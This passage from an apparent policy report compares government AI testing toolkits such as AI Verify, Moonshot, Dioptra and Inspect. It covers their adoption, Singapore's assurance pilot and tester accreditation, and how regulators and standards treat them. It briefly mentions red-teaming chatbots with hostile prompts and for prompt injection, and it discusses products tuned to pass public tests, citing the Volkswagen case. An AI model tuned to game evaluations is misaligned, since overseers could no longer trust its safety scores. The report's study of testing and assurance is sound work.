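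The share of code written outside the government bodies is hard to measure because public records rarely separate employees, contractors and volunteers. For JATIC it is probably close to 100%. NIST welcomes contributions to Dioptra, according to its *Dioptra Overview*, but credits the software only to its own employees and contractors. J-AISI's task force wrote no code for the Japanese tool in its first year. In Singapore, the known contributions come mostly from organisations with a formal relationship to the Foundation or the government, such as H2O.ai, the testing company Resaro and the Government Technology Agency. So far, making these projects open source has mainly let outsiders read and reuse the code rather than write it.

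### When a government stops maintaining a tool

A government that loses interest in a toolkit can't take back what it has released. Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 are irrevocable for users who follow their terms, so a company could keep using its copy of AI Verify or Dioptra indefinitely. It could also start a "fork", a separate version that it develops itself. Ecosyste.ms counted 59 forks of Moonshot in February 2026, though many forks are copies that nobody develops.

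The software would still become outdated without maintenance. Moonshot requires Python 3.11, a version of the programming language that is due to stop receiving security fixes in October 2027. If Moonshot were not updated by then, its users would have to run it on unsupported software or adapt it themselves. The data-disclosure test, which uses GPT-4o as its judge, would stop working even sooner if OpenAI withdrew that model and nobody chose a replacement. A test that still runs can also become misleading, for example if new models have learned its public questions in training.

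AI Verify's tests for tabular data would last longer, because the formula for a true positive rate doesn't change. Dioptra users could keep running their own attacks, but they normally download its ready-made containers from NIST's GitHub account. If NIST deleted those containers, users without copies would have to build them from the source code.

A fork would also lose the government's name, because Apache 2.0 gives no right to use trademarks. Only the Foundation's account can publish updates to its existing packages on PyPI, so existing users would have to find the new version and decide whether to trust it. A bank that chose AI Verify because a regulator backed it may see little reason to prefer a fork to a commercial product.

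XAITK, which moved from DARPA to JATIC, shows that a tool can continue after its first funder stops supporting it. Dioptra and the Japanese tool look more vulnerable to losing their funders, because no outside group regularly maintains either one yet. The Foundation's members could probably afford to take over AI Verify or Moonshot, but the charter does not require them to.

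## How far companies and auditors use the toolkits

Companies and testing firms have tried several of the toolkits, but there is little public evidence that auditors rely on them. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a 2025 programme that matched companies with outside testers, most testers ran their own software, even though a toolkit publisher had organised the programme. Inspect, the British toolkit, has far more downloads than Moonshot or Dioptra and several times as many GitHub stars.

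### What counts as use

GitHub stars are the weakest evidence of use. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add with one click, so people may star a toolkit they never install, and a bank's testers may use one every week without bookmarking it. A fork shows only slightly more interest than a star.

A download shows only that a person or program fetched the software. PyPI Stats, which counts downloads of Python packages, explains that some organisations keep a complete copy of the public package index and automatically download every new version of every package. Automated testing also inflates the count. A team that runs 1,000 tests a day, each on a fresh machine, can cause 30,000 downloads a month. But a company can download a package once and share it with 500 employees. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* warns that such counts are highly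 inaccurate.

A case study that names the organisation is better evidence, since it shows that the organisation ran a test. But companies choose which tests to publicise, and a company whose product failed badly will probably not publish the results. A case study can also mention a toolkit that was used for only a small part of the testing.

A published test report is stronger evidence of use if it gives the software version, test data and scores, because other people can then check the result. The strongest evidence is an audit that relied on the tool, meaning that a different score would have changed the auditor's conclusion. An auditor may run a toolkit but base the conclusion on interviews and documents instead.

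### Stars, forks and downloads

| Toolkit | GitHub stars | Forks | Package downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1,281 (about September 2025); 2,170 (June 2026) | 286; 550 | About 860,000 a week (mid-2026) |
| Moonshot | 293 (December 2025); 308 (February 2026) | 57; 59 | 19 a week (spring 2026) |
| Dioptra | 260 (August 2025) | 46 | – |
| AI Verify | – | – | 112 a week for the core package (March 2026) |
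| MAITE, from JATIC | – | – | 131 in 17 days for one version (2026) |

The star and fork counts for Dioptra come from NIST's GitHub page. Those for Moonshot and Inspect come from two directories of open-source projects, Ecosyste.ms and Good First Issue. The Good First Issue entries are *aiverify-foundation/moonshot* and *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai*, and the Ecosyste.ms entry for Inspect is *ukgovernmentbeis/inspect_ai*.

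In late summer 2025, Inspect had about five times as many stars and six times as many forks as Dioptra. Moonshot gained 15 stars in the seven weeks to early February 2026, or about two a week, while Inspect gained roughly 20 a week between September and June. Age doesn't explain the difference, because Inspect and Moonshot both came out in May 2024.

The gap in downloads is much larger, but automated traffic probably accounts for a lot of it. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* lists 3.7 million downloads in 30 days, including those by automated testing systems. Its figures also imply about 24 million downloads over the latest quarter, so the first two months must have averaged about 10 million each before downloads fell by more than 60%. Most of Inspect's users are unlikely to have stopped using it within a month, but a few large automated systems could easily have caused the fall when they stopped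 reinstalling it.

Moonshot and AI Verify have so few recorded downloads that even a little automated traffic matters. DepScope's *aiverify-test-engine* lists 112 weekly downloads of AI Verify's core package, and another, undated DepScope record lists 128. DepScope lists 19 for the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot package. If the count includes downloads made to copy the package index, one new copy that fetched all 25 versions of Moonshot would produce more downloads than the package had that week.

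These counts also miss some users. People can install Moonshot from its source code, and the version for automatic testing comes as a Docker image, which the package index doesn't count. NIST tells Dioptra users to run it from containers. The MAITE figure, from Anaconda's *maite*, covers only one of the library's download sources, and military testers may use the Pentagon's own server. An earlier version of MAITE had about 1,800 downloads there.

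Download counts don't measure how many organisations use each toolkit. But probably few software teams regularly install Moonshot or AI Verify from the package index, since a few dozen teams with automated tests would produce much higher counts.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 to learn how specialist firms test LLM applications in real use. By May they had matched 17 deployers, the organisations that use or sell the applications, with 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the others came from eight places, including Britain, Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

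Every application had to use a language model or a model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application. The rules also required technical tests of the whole application, which excluded process checks and tests of the underlying model alone.

Sixteen of the applications were in use, though seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve applications were for employees and five for the public. In 12 cases, a person took part in the application's work, for example by checking a draft before sending it.

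The deployers decided which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy came first, with 15 cases, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the application's use, with nine each. The tests varied widely, as these five examples show:

| Deployer | Application | Tester | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport | Chatbot for travellers | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Sent thousands of hostile prompts; invented types of passenger and generated unusual questions from them |
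| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports, with recommended follow-up | Softserve | Compared extracted facts and recommendations with answers from a medical expert |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealthy clients | PwC | Measured invented and contradictory statements; compared repeated drafts from the same input |
| NCS | Assistant that rewrites software code | Parasoft | Checked the new code against NCS's standard security and coding rules |
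| Tookitaki | Assistant for investigating money laundering | Resaro | Added errors and missing values to 100 ordinary queries |

The hospital test shows why outside testers often need access to an application's parts. The application first extracts facts from a patient's reports, then uses medical guidelines to recommend when doctors should examine the patient again. Softserve first compared only the final output with the expert's answer. It later also checked whether the extracted facts were correct and whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the guidelines.

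The application might get nine of ten facts in a colonoscopy report right but miss the number of polyps. A score that weights every fact equally would be 90%, although the missing number could lead to the wrong follow-up. The check on the extracted facts would find the error, and ordinary code could do the comparison without an LLM judge.

Thirteen of the 17 deployers reported difficulty finding suitable test data, the most common problem. Testers used simulated situations in ten cases, data written for the application in nine, red teaming in seven and standard benchmarks in five. They used LLM judges and human reviewers in 13 or 14 tests each. The two figures are swapped between the Foundation's text and its table.

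Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, because choosing the risks and designing the tests took up much of their time. PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

The published findings cover only testing methods. The Foundation concluded that deployers should start with the risks specific to their product, expect to create much of their own test data, examine intermediate steps, and have people check the LLM judges. Neither the Foundation nor IMDA asked for the test results, so the public cannot tell whether any of the 17 applications did badly.

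### Which software the pilot's testers used

Ten testers in the pilot used their own proprietary platforms, and the others combined custom scripts with testing libraries they already had. The Foundation does not report that anyone used Moonshot, although it wanted the pilot to help set Moonshot's future direction. Some of the scripts may have included parts of Moonshot, but a tester's participation in the pilot does not show that it used Moonshot.

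One likely reason is that testing firms sell their methods, and potential customers would have less reason to hire a firm that used a free public tool. Some testers were reluctant to reveal much about their techniques in the Foundation's report. They might have chosen their own software even if Moonshot had been just as good.

Another reason is that Moonshot's ready-made tests didn't match what most deployers needed. Its Starter Kit cookbooks consist mostly of standard benchmarks, which the testers seldom used except for general risks such as toxic content. A standard benchmark can't show whether a hospital's application has extracted the correct polyp count. Moonshot accepts custom datasets and metrics, but a specialist firm that has to write both gains little by switching from a platform its staff already know.

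The pilot shows even less about AI Verify. The pilot's rules favoured products built on language models, which AI Verify mostly cannot test, and excluded the process checks that make up most of the AI Verify Testing Framework. A bank could regularly test its lending models with AI Verify without joining a programme like this, and outsiders would have no record of it because the software runs on the bank's own computers. Companies can also support the Foundation without running its software, so their statements of support are not evidence that they use it.

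### Singapore Airlines and the sandbox

The search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website answers travel questions from the airline's documents. IMDA worked with the airline and Resaro on an outside test, which followed several rounds of internal testing. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method in detail.

The partners considered five risks: inaccuracy, toxic content, bias, privacy violations and hostile inputs. They focused on inaccuracy because it remained a key concern even with the airline's safeguards. A wrong answer about travel requirements could cost the airline money or damage its reputation.

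Resaro built a set of 2,800 questions. It used a language model to write about two-thirds of them and made the rest by altering the airline's own test questions, for example with misspellings and synonyms. It then split each reply and correct answer into separate claims, and an LLM judge compared them.

The main score, F1, combines precision with completeness, which Resaro calls recall. In the earlier example of a shop's chatbot, precision was 80% and recall was 50%, so F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. This is slightly below the ordinary average of 0.65 because an imbalance between the two lowers F1. Other scores showed whether the assistant had found the right documents and whether its claims followed from them.

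Resaro used its own software to generate the questions and does not mention a government toolkit. Readers can copy the method, but they can't judge the assistant because Resaro published no scores. Resaro suggests that future tests also measure how clear and relevant the replies are, repeat each question because the answers can vary, and give important claims more weight. Without weights, omitting a visa requirement lowers the score no more than omitting a minor detail about meals.

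IMDA's Starter Kit for LLM applications also recommends splitting replies into claims and testing document retrieval separately. Singapore may therefore influence outside testers more through its written methods than through its software.

In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which followed the pilot, the Starter Kit serves as "baseline guidance", while using the Moonshot software is optional, according to IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). If participants use another tool to test something that Moonshot covers, IMDA wants to know why. Their answers could be more useful to Moonshot's developers than download counts, because they would show whether the problem is missing tests, difficult installation or habit.

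Testing firms run the tests in their own or the deployer's computing environment, and the results stay confidential by default. Participants must publish some details in case studies, including the testing tools, metrics, thresholds, difficulties and effort. The case studies could show which toolkits the testers chose, but not how the products scored.

To qualify for the sandbox, a test must teach IMDA and the Foundation something new. In July 2025 their examples included AI agents, data disclosure and industries that the pilot had not covered. This makes the sandbox useful for research but unrepresentative of ordinary testing, since a company running a standard test on a standard chatbot may not qualify. IMDA was also working on paying part of the testers' fees, so some of these tests might not happen without public money.

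### Trials in Japan and the cost of testing

The companies in the Japanese task force ran the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, which is better evidence of use than stars or downloads. However, they ran it to suggest improvements, and the Japan AI Safety Institute does not report that any of them adopted it for their products. The institute's reports on the task force do not include a count of users.

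The members explained why companies find it hard to justify any testing. Successful safety work prevents accidents, but it is difficult to show an accident that didn't happen in a budget. A company that has never had a serious accident may decide that accepting the risk is cheaper. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's full report, keeping proper evidence is also a burden, because testers need to record the model version, prompts, data, settings and logs, as well as the reason for each verdict.

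A free toolkit saves little of the work of testing. In Singapore's pilot, most of the 50 to 100 hours of work went into choosing risks, designing tests and finding data, which people have to do whichever software they use. The Japanese companies suggested linking test results to contracts, for example by requiring a supplier to retest after an update or hand over its logs. A supplier would then have a commercial reason to test, although it could still choose a private tool instead.

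### What government evaluators choose

Governments' own use of a toolkit is good evidence of its value, because official evaluators need it to work and often have the staff to replace it. Inspect also has the clearest record of government use. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes a shared collection of tests that the UK AI Security Institute created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The tests cover subjects from coding and mathematics to cybersecurity, and outside contributors can add more. An evaluator who needs a common benchmark can often take one from the collection instead of programming it.

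Japan AISI also planned to run the automated part of its own toolkit with existing software such as Inspect. If it did, some users of the Japanese toolkit also use British software.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency built Litmus to test government chatbots, even though it had contributed to Moonshot, which does the same kind of work. This suggests that agencies wanted a ready-made service, with prompts and a default threshold, more than a toolkit to set up themselves. It doesn't prove that the Government Technology Agency rejected Moonshot, since Litmus may share code with it.

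In the United States, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation began in July 2026 with three image-analysis tasks, covering quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Dioptra could be useful there because it has been used with image models, but the programme's existence is not evidence that it runs on Dioptra.

This evidence also does not show which software the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for evaluating advanced AI, uses in its own work, or what the international network of government institutes used in its joint tests. CAISI's choice would be particularly informative because NIST developed Dioptra. If CAISI used Inspect instead, that would probably reflect what its evaluators need rather than loyalty to a government's own tool.

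## Whether regulators rely on the toolkits

The main AI laws of Texas, Colorado, Japan and the European Union do not name any of the five toolkits. When officials have given a testing method a formal role, it has usually been a written framework or guide, not software. A tool or method becomes a regulatory reference point when a law, regulator, accreditor, public buyer or standard names it as a way to show compliance or competence. The table gives the strongest example of each of these routes.

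| Route | Strongest example | What gains standing |
|---|---|---|
| Law or supervisory guidance | Texas's AI law | NIST's Generative AI Profile, a written framework |
| Crosswalk | NIST's tables for AI Verify | The AI Verify Testing Framework, without legal effect |
| Accreditation of testers | Singapore's programme for testing firms | The Starter Kit for LLM applications |
| Public procurement | The Pentagon's recommendation of JATIC | The software, but only as advice |
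| International standards | A table matching AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing official, since AI Verify's own publisher issued the table |

### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

Texas protects some companies that test their systems or follow a recognised framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a few uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that a court finds impossible to fix. But a company is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing (including red teaming), through feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risks.

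The law names a NIST framework but none of NIST's software. A company that found a violation with Moonshot would have the same protection as one that used its own script, and the law sets no minimum number of test prompts. The attorney general can ask which metrics a company uses, so an investigation could still expose a careless test.

A company could argue that the AI Verify Testing Framework is another recognised framework, and NIST's crosswalks would support the argument. But a list of process checks may not count as a framework for managing risk. AI Verify's fairness scores would be weak evidence by themselves, because under the Texas law unequal results for two groups are not enough to show an intent to discriminate.

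Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave NIST's work a larger role. Companies that used AI for important decisions about people had to take "reasonable care". They could show this with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge from x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

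Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, mentions neither NIST nor testing software. Developers must describe a system's intended uses, known limitations and training data to their customers. Those customers must notify people when the system influences an important decision about them. A test report could help a developer describe the limitations, but the law does not require testing.

The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the bill removes important safety and testing requirements, including the duties to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk-management programme. Colorado first offered companies credit for building such a programme around NIST's framework two years earlier, but they can no longer count on that credit under the new law.

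### Europe, Japan and financial regulators

The EU's AI Act requires more testing than either state does but also leaves the choice of tool open. Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", without naming any.

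A toolkit could still gain standing in Europe through a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. If a standard specified a robustness test that AI Verify can run, companies could use AI Verify, or any other software that runs the same test, to produce part of their evidence.

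Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that sets no fines and relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation. J-AISI released its toolkit more than three months later, so the law could not have named it. The government could recommend the toolkit in guidance, but that would not oblige anyone to use it.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority, had the most obvious opportunity to name a toolkit, because its own Veritas software is now part of AI Verify. It issued guidelines on AI risks on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, and let firms tailor their approach to their own risks. Xinhua's account mentions no testing software, and requiring one toolkit would fit badly with that flexibility.

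The expectations on testing probably won't apply to banks until October 2028. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists evaluation and testing among the draft's controls for the AI life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the life-cycle controls start on 7 October 2028, a year after the requirements on oversight.

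Financial institutions will also be accountable for AI that other companies supply, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A bank that buys a credit model could use Veritas to check the vendor's claims, but a favorable report from the vendor wouldn't relieve the bank of responsibility.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore publishes an "AI Risk Management Toolkit". Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes it as a set of resources for managing AI risks, which the authority developed with 24 banks, insurers and other companies. It appears to be guidance rather than testing software.

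Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, helps firms test AI that they are ready to use in live markets. Its technical partner for this service is Advai, a private company. Advai may well use Inspect for some of the work, but the FCA has not made Inspect the official way to test a financial product.

### What a crosswalk match proves

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. The first one for AI Verify, from NIST (2023), has 19 rows, one for each category in NIST's AI RMF. The row on testing looks like this, with the AI Verify items in alphabetical order:

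| NIST AI RMF | AI Verify Testing Framework |
|---|---|
| MEASURE 2: evaluating AI systems for trustworthy characteristics | Accountability 9.1–9.5; data governance 8.1–8.4; explainability 2.1; fairness 7.2, 7.4.2, 7.6–7.9; human agency and oversight 10.1.2; inclusive growth 11.1; reproducibility 3.11, 3.14; robustness 6.1–6.3, 6.5; safety 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6; security 5.5; transparency 1.2 |

This one NIST category matches items from all 11 of AI Verify's principles. The match is reasonable because the category is so broad, but it does little to help a company decide what evidence to collect.

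NIST's (2025) crosswalk for generative AI is more detailed, with 212 rows, each for one action in NIST's Generative AI Profile. The table contains only codes, so the description below comes from the profile.

| NIST Generative AI Profile | AI Verify Testing Framework |
|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007: red-team the system to see how it withstands attacks such as prompt injection | Safety 4.1.1 |

Nine of NIST's actions match a single AI Verify check, Safety 4.1.1, including red teaming for leaks of personal data and running benchmarks for biased output. Another, Accountability 9.10.1, matches 19 actions. Such overlaps are unavoidable because AI Verify has only 104 checks for generative AI. But a company with thorough evidence on prompt injection could mark Safety 4.1.1 "Yes" even if it had done nothing about bias.

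A match therefore means that two items deal with related topics. A company that has already collected evidence for AI Verify can save time by using the table as an index to NIST's profile. It still has to read each NIST action and decide whether its evidence is sufficient, and regulators do not have to accept the match. The tables also do not cover test scores.

The crosswalk's publishers describe its value differently. NIST says it helps organisations follow the two countries' "recommendations", while the AI Verify Foundation cites the minister, Josephine Teo, as saying it will help businesses meet their AI safety "obligations" in both countries. NIST's word is more accurate because both frameworks are voluntary. The Texas law comes closest to supporting Teo's description, but it offers companies a legal defence rather than imposing an obligation.

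AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organisation manages AI. The table below shortens it.

| Area of ISO/IEC 42001 | Matching headings in AI Verify |
|---|---|
| AI policies | Organisational considerations |
| Roles and reporting of concerns | Accountability; organisational considerations |
| Resources | Organisational considerations |
| Assessing impacts | Safety; inclusive growth |
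| AI system life cycle | Nine of the 11 principles (all but transparency and inclusive growth); organisational considerations |
| Data | Reproducibility; robustness; data governance |
| Information for users and others | Transparency |
| Use of AI systems | Organisational considerations |
| Suppliers and customers | Accountability |

Three of the nine areas match only "organisational considerations", a heading that is neither among AI Verify's 11 principles nor in the 2025 version of the framework. The Foundation may have moved those items to accountability, which has twice as many checks in the 2025 version as in the toolkit's built-in list. The table also seems to use old numbering, since its safety items stop at 4.6, while those in NIST's 2025 crosswalk run to 4.10. A company that uses the ISO table with the current framework will have to find some of the checks itself.

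Testing is also a small part of ISO/IEC 42001. Of the 38 controls in the table, only the one on verification and validation is mainly about testing. A certifier would want to see that a company had defined its tests and criteria, but the company would not get a certificate for a good AI Verify report.

### Accrediting the testers

The AI Verify Foundation runs Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which officially recognises firms that test other companies' generative AI applications. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* covered the announcement in May 2026, and the programme launched on 14 October. Teo explained in The Edge Singapore that the programme exists because companies that want proper testing ask, "who can I trust as a tester?"

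AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five criteria:

| Criterion | What the Foundation checks |
|---|---|
| Technical competence | Whether the firm can deliver the specific testing services it claims, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit for LLM applications |
| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Finances | Whether the firm is financially sustainable |
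| Operations | Whether it is ready to take on work and has enough capacity |
| Business scope | Whether its capabilities match the business it has declared |

To qualify, a firm has to offer testing as a service, not just sell testing software. The Foundation charges no fees and may introduce accredited firms to potential customers. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and to renew it a firm has to apply and meet any new criteria. This term is sensible because a firm that was good at testing chatbots last year may know little about the products its customers are buying now.

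At the launch the Foundation accredited its first five firms, which Chee lists: Resaro, Vulcan, PwC Singapore, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. At least four had already worked on Singapore's testing projects. AIDX and Vulcan appear in the Starter Kit's case studies, and PwC and Resaro took part in the pilot. This overlap is unsurprising in a small market, but it means it is not yet clear how the programme would judge a competent firm with unfamiliar methods. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, has encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply.

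Each firm's accreditation covers only particular kinds of testing. For example, a firm accredited to test chatbots for invented facts can truthfully call itself accredited, but it has no recognised competence in testing an agent that moves money between bank accounts. A bank that wants to test such an agent should ask for the firm's documented scope of accreditation before it signs a contract.

The AI Verify Foundation also warns that accreditation does not guarantee or certify that a tested system is safe. An assessment doesn't cover new risks, differences in how a customer deploys the system, or problems from connecting it to other companies' software. It applies only to the system as it was when tested. If an accredited firm tests a hospital's chatbot in March and the vendor replaces the underlying model in June, the March results no longer describe what patients are using. The hospital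 remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

The programme does more for the Starter Kit than for Moonshot. Its criteria mention the Kit, a written guide, as an example of what assessors compare a firm's services with, but mention no software. Ten of the testers in the pilot used their own platforms, so requiring Moonshot would have put off many of the firms that the Foundation wants to attract. Moonshot can still benefit indirectly. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* says that Moonshot's tools will help developers carry out the Kit's tests. However, applicants that use Moonshot have no stated advantage, and AI Verify gains nothing because the programme excludes predictive models.

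In Singapore's programme, IMDA writes the guide, and its subsidiary writes Moonshot and accredits the testers. If the guide recommends a poor method, the accreditor has an institutional reason not to criticise it. Britain separates these roles more clearly for ISO/IEC 42001. An international committee wrote the standard, UKAS accredited BSI as the first certifier after a pilot, and BSI assesses companies. But BSI assesses how a company manages AI, while Singapore's accredited firms test the product itself, which is more relevant to a customer worried about wrong answers.

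### Public contracts

Government buyers can make suppliers use a toolkit without a new law by requiring its results in a contract. The Pentagon has come closest by recommending JATIC to its own programmes, but no known public contract requires a supplier to provide scores from JATIC or any of the other four toolkits.

Singapore's agencies can use Litmus to test their own chatbots. A buyer who wanted results from Dioptra would have to design the experiment before asking suppliers to run it.

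The accreditation programme is an easier option for buyers because they don't need to choose the testing software. A health ministry could require an accredited firm to test a chatbot with at least 200 realistic prompts, and require the supplier to hand over every failed reply. It could also raise the requirement in its next contract, which is much quicker than amending a law.

### International standards

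The toolkits' makers contribute to standards mainly through staff and written drafts. J-AISI's small team works on international standards as one of its duties. In 2025 NIST started its Zero Drafts project, in which it writes early texts with public comment and offers them to standards bodies. One of the project's topics is AI testing and evaluation.

Singapore has said more about its aims for standards than about its particular contributions to them. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, IMDA's Denise Wong calls for testers, companies, researchers and policymakers to turn what they learn from testing into practical standards. The Foundation also tells firms that joining its accreditation programme will let them help shape standards. There is little public evidence that an ISO/IEC committee has adopted a test from any of the five toolkits.

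Whether regulators rely on the toolkits may matter less than it seems, because a standard on AI testing would normally describe what a good test involves and let people choose the software. Software changes much faster than a committee can revise a standard. A toolkit could still show that the test works in practice, and companies could use the toolkit as a starting point.

Standards bodies are also developing their own services. In October, BSI, Britain's national standards body, launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, LLM performance and risk management for AI products (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI is not a government department, so a company that wants a trusted name on its test results may be able to get one without using a state-built toolkit.

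### The argument over official methods

Teo wants the accreditation programme to set standards and maintain confidence in the testers. A company buying a test usually can't judge the tester's methods. The same argument supports an official test method, which would let buyers compare one product's results with another's.

A common method could also save money. If each test took 50 to 100 hours, as many did in Singapore's pilot, a supplier and its testers could spend 500 to 1,000 hours satisfying ten customers who each demanded a different test. If all ten accepted one method, the supplier could run it once and use some of the time saved to test issues particular to each customer. The saving would be smaller for products that each customer connects to its own data, because most of the important failures would depend on that data.

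The first risk is that companies design products to pass the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions only during the test. An AI company could get misleading scores without deliberately cheating. If a regulator required testing with a public set of prompts, developers would fix the failures they saw, and their scores would improve faster than the safety of their products.

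Supporters of official methods can reply that this is an argument for better tests. The EU added emissions tests on real roads, where it is harder to program a car for the test. JAI-Trust's secret questions are meant to serve a similar purpose for language models, but they make the testing less transparent. A regulator could instead publish the method and have an accredited tester write new prompts each time, although the results would be harder to compare.

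Official tests can also become outdated. If a law required Moonshot's data-disclosure test in its current form, companies might have to keep using GPT-4o as the judge after better judges became available. Texas avoids part of this problem by referring to the most recent version of NIST's profile, but this lets a federal agency change what Texas law rewards without a vote in Texas. Singapore's 12-month accreditation forces a regular review of the testers but not of the guide.

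The Japanese task force's warning that uniform standards could make tests less effective applies to both problems. On the other side, EPIC's objection to Colorado's new law is reasonable because some companies will do no risk management if the government doesn't require any. The two positions are compatible, since a government can require companies to test for relevant risks and disclose how they did it without making them all run the same prompts.

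False assurance is the hardest risk to manage because it depends on how people react to a good result. Suppose 100 products have a serious fault and buyers' own checks would catch 60 of them. An official test that catches half of any group of faulty products would catch 20 of the remaining 40, bringing the total to 80. But if buyers see the official result and stop checking, the official test alone would catch only 50. Buyers would then be worse off than before the test existed, even though it works as designed.

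The AI Verify Foundation openly states the limits of accreditation and leaves the final decision to the buyer, but many buyers will see only the word "accredited" in a sales presentation. A warning about these limits would be more effective on the test report, beside the score, with the date, the version tested and the risks the tester did not examine.
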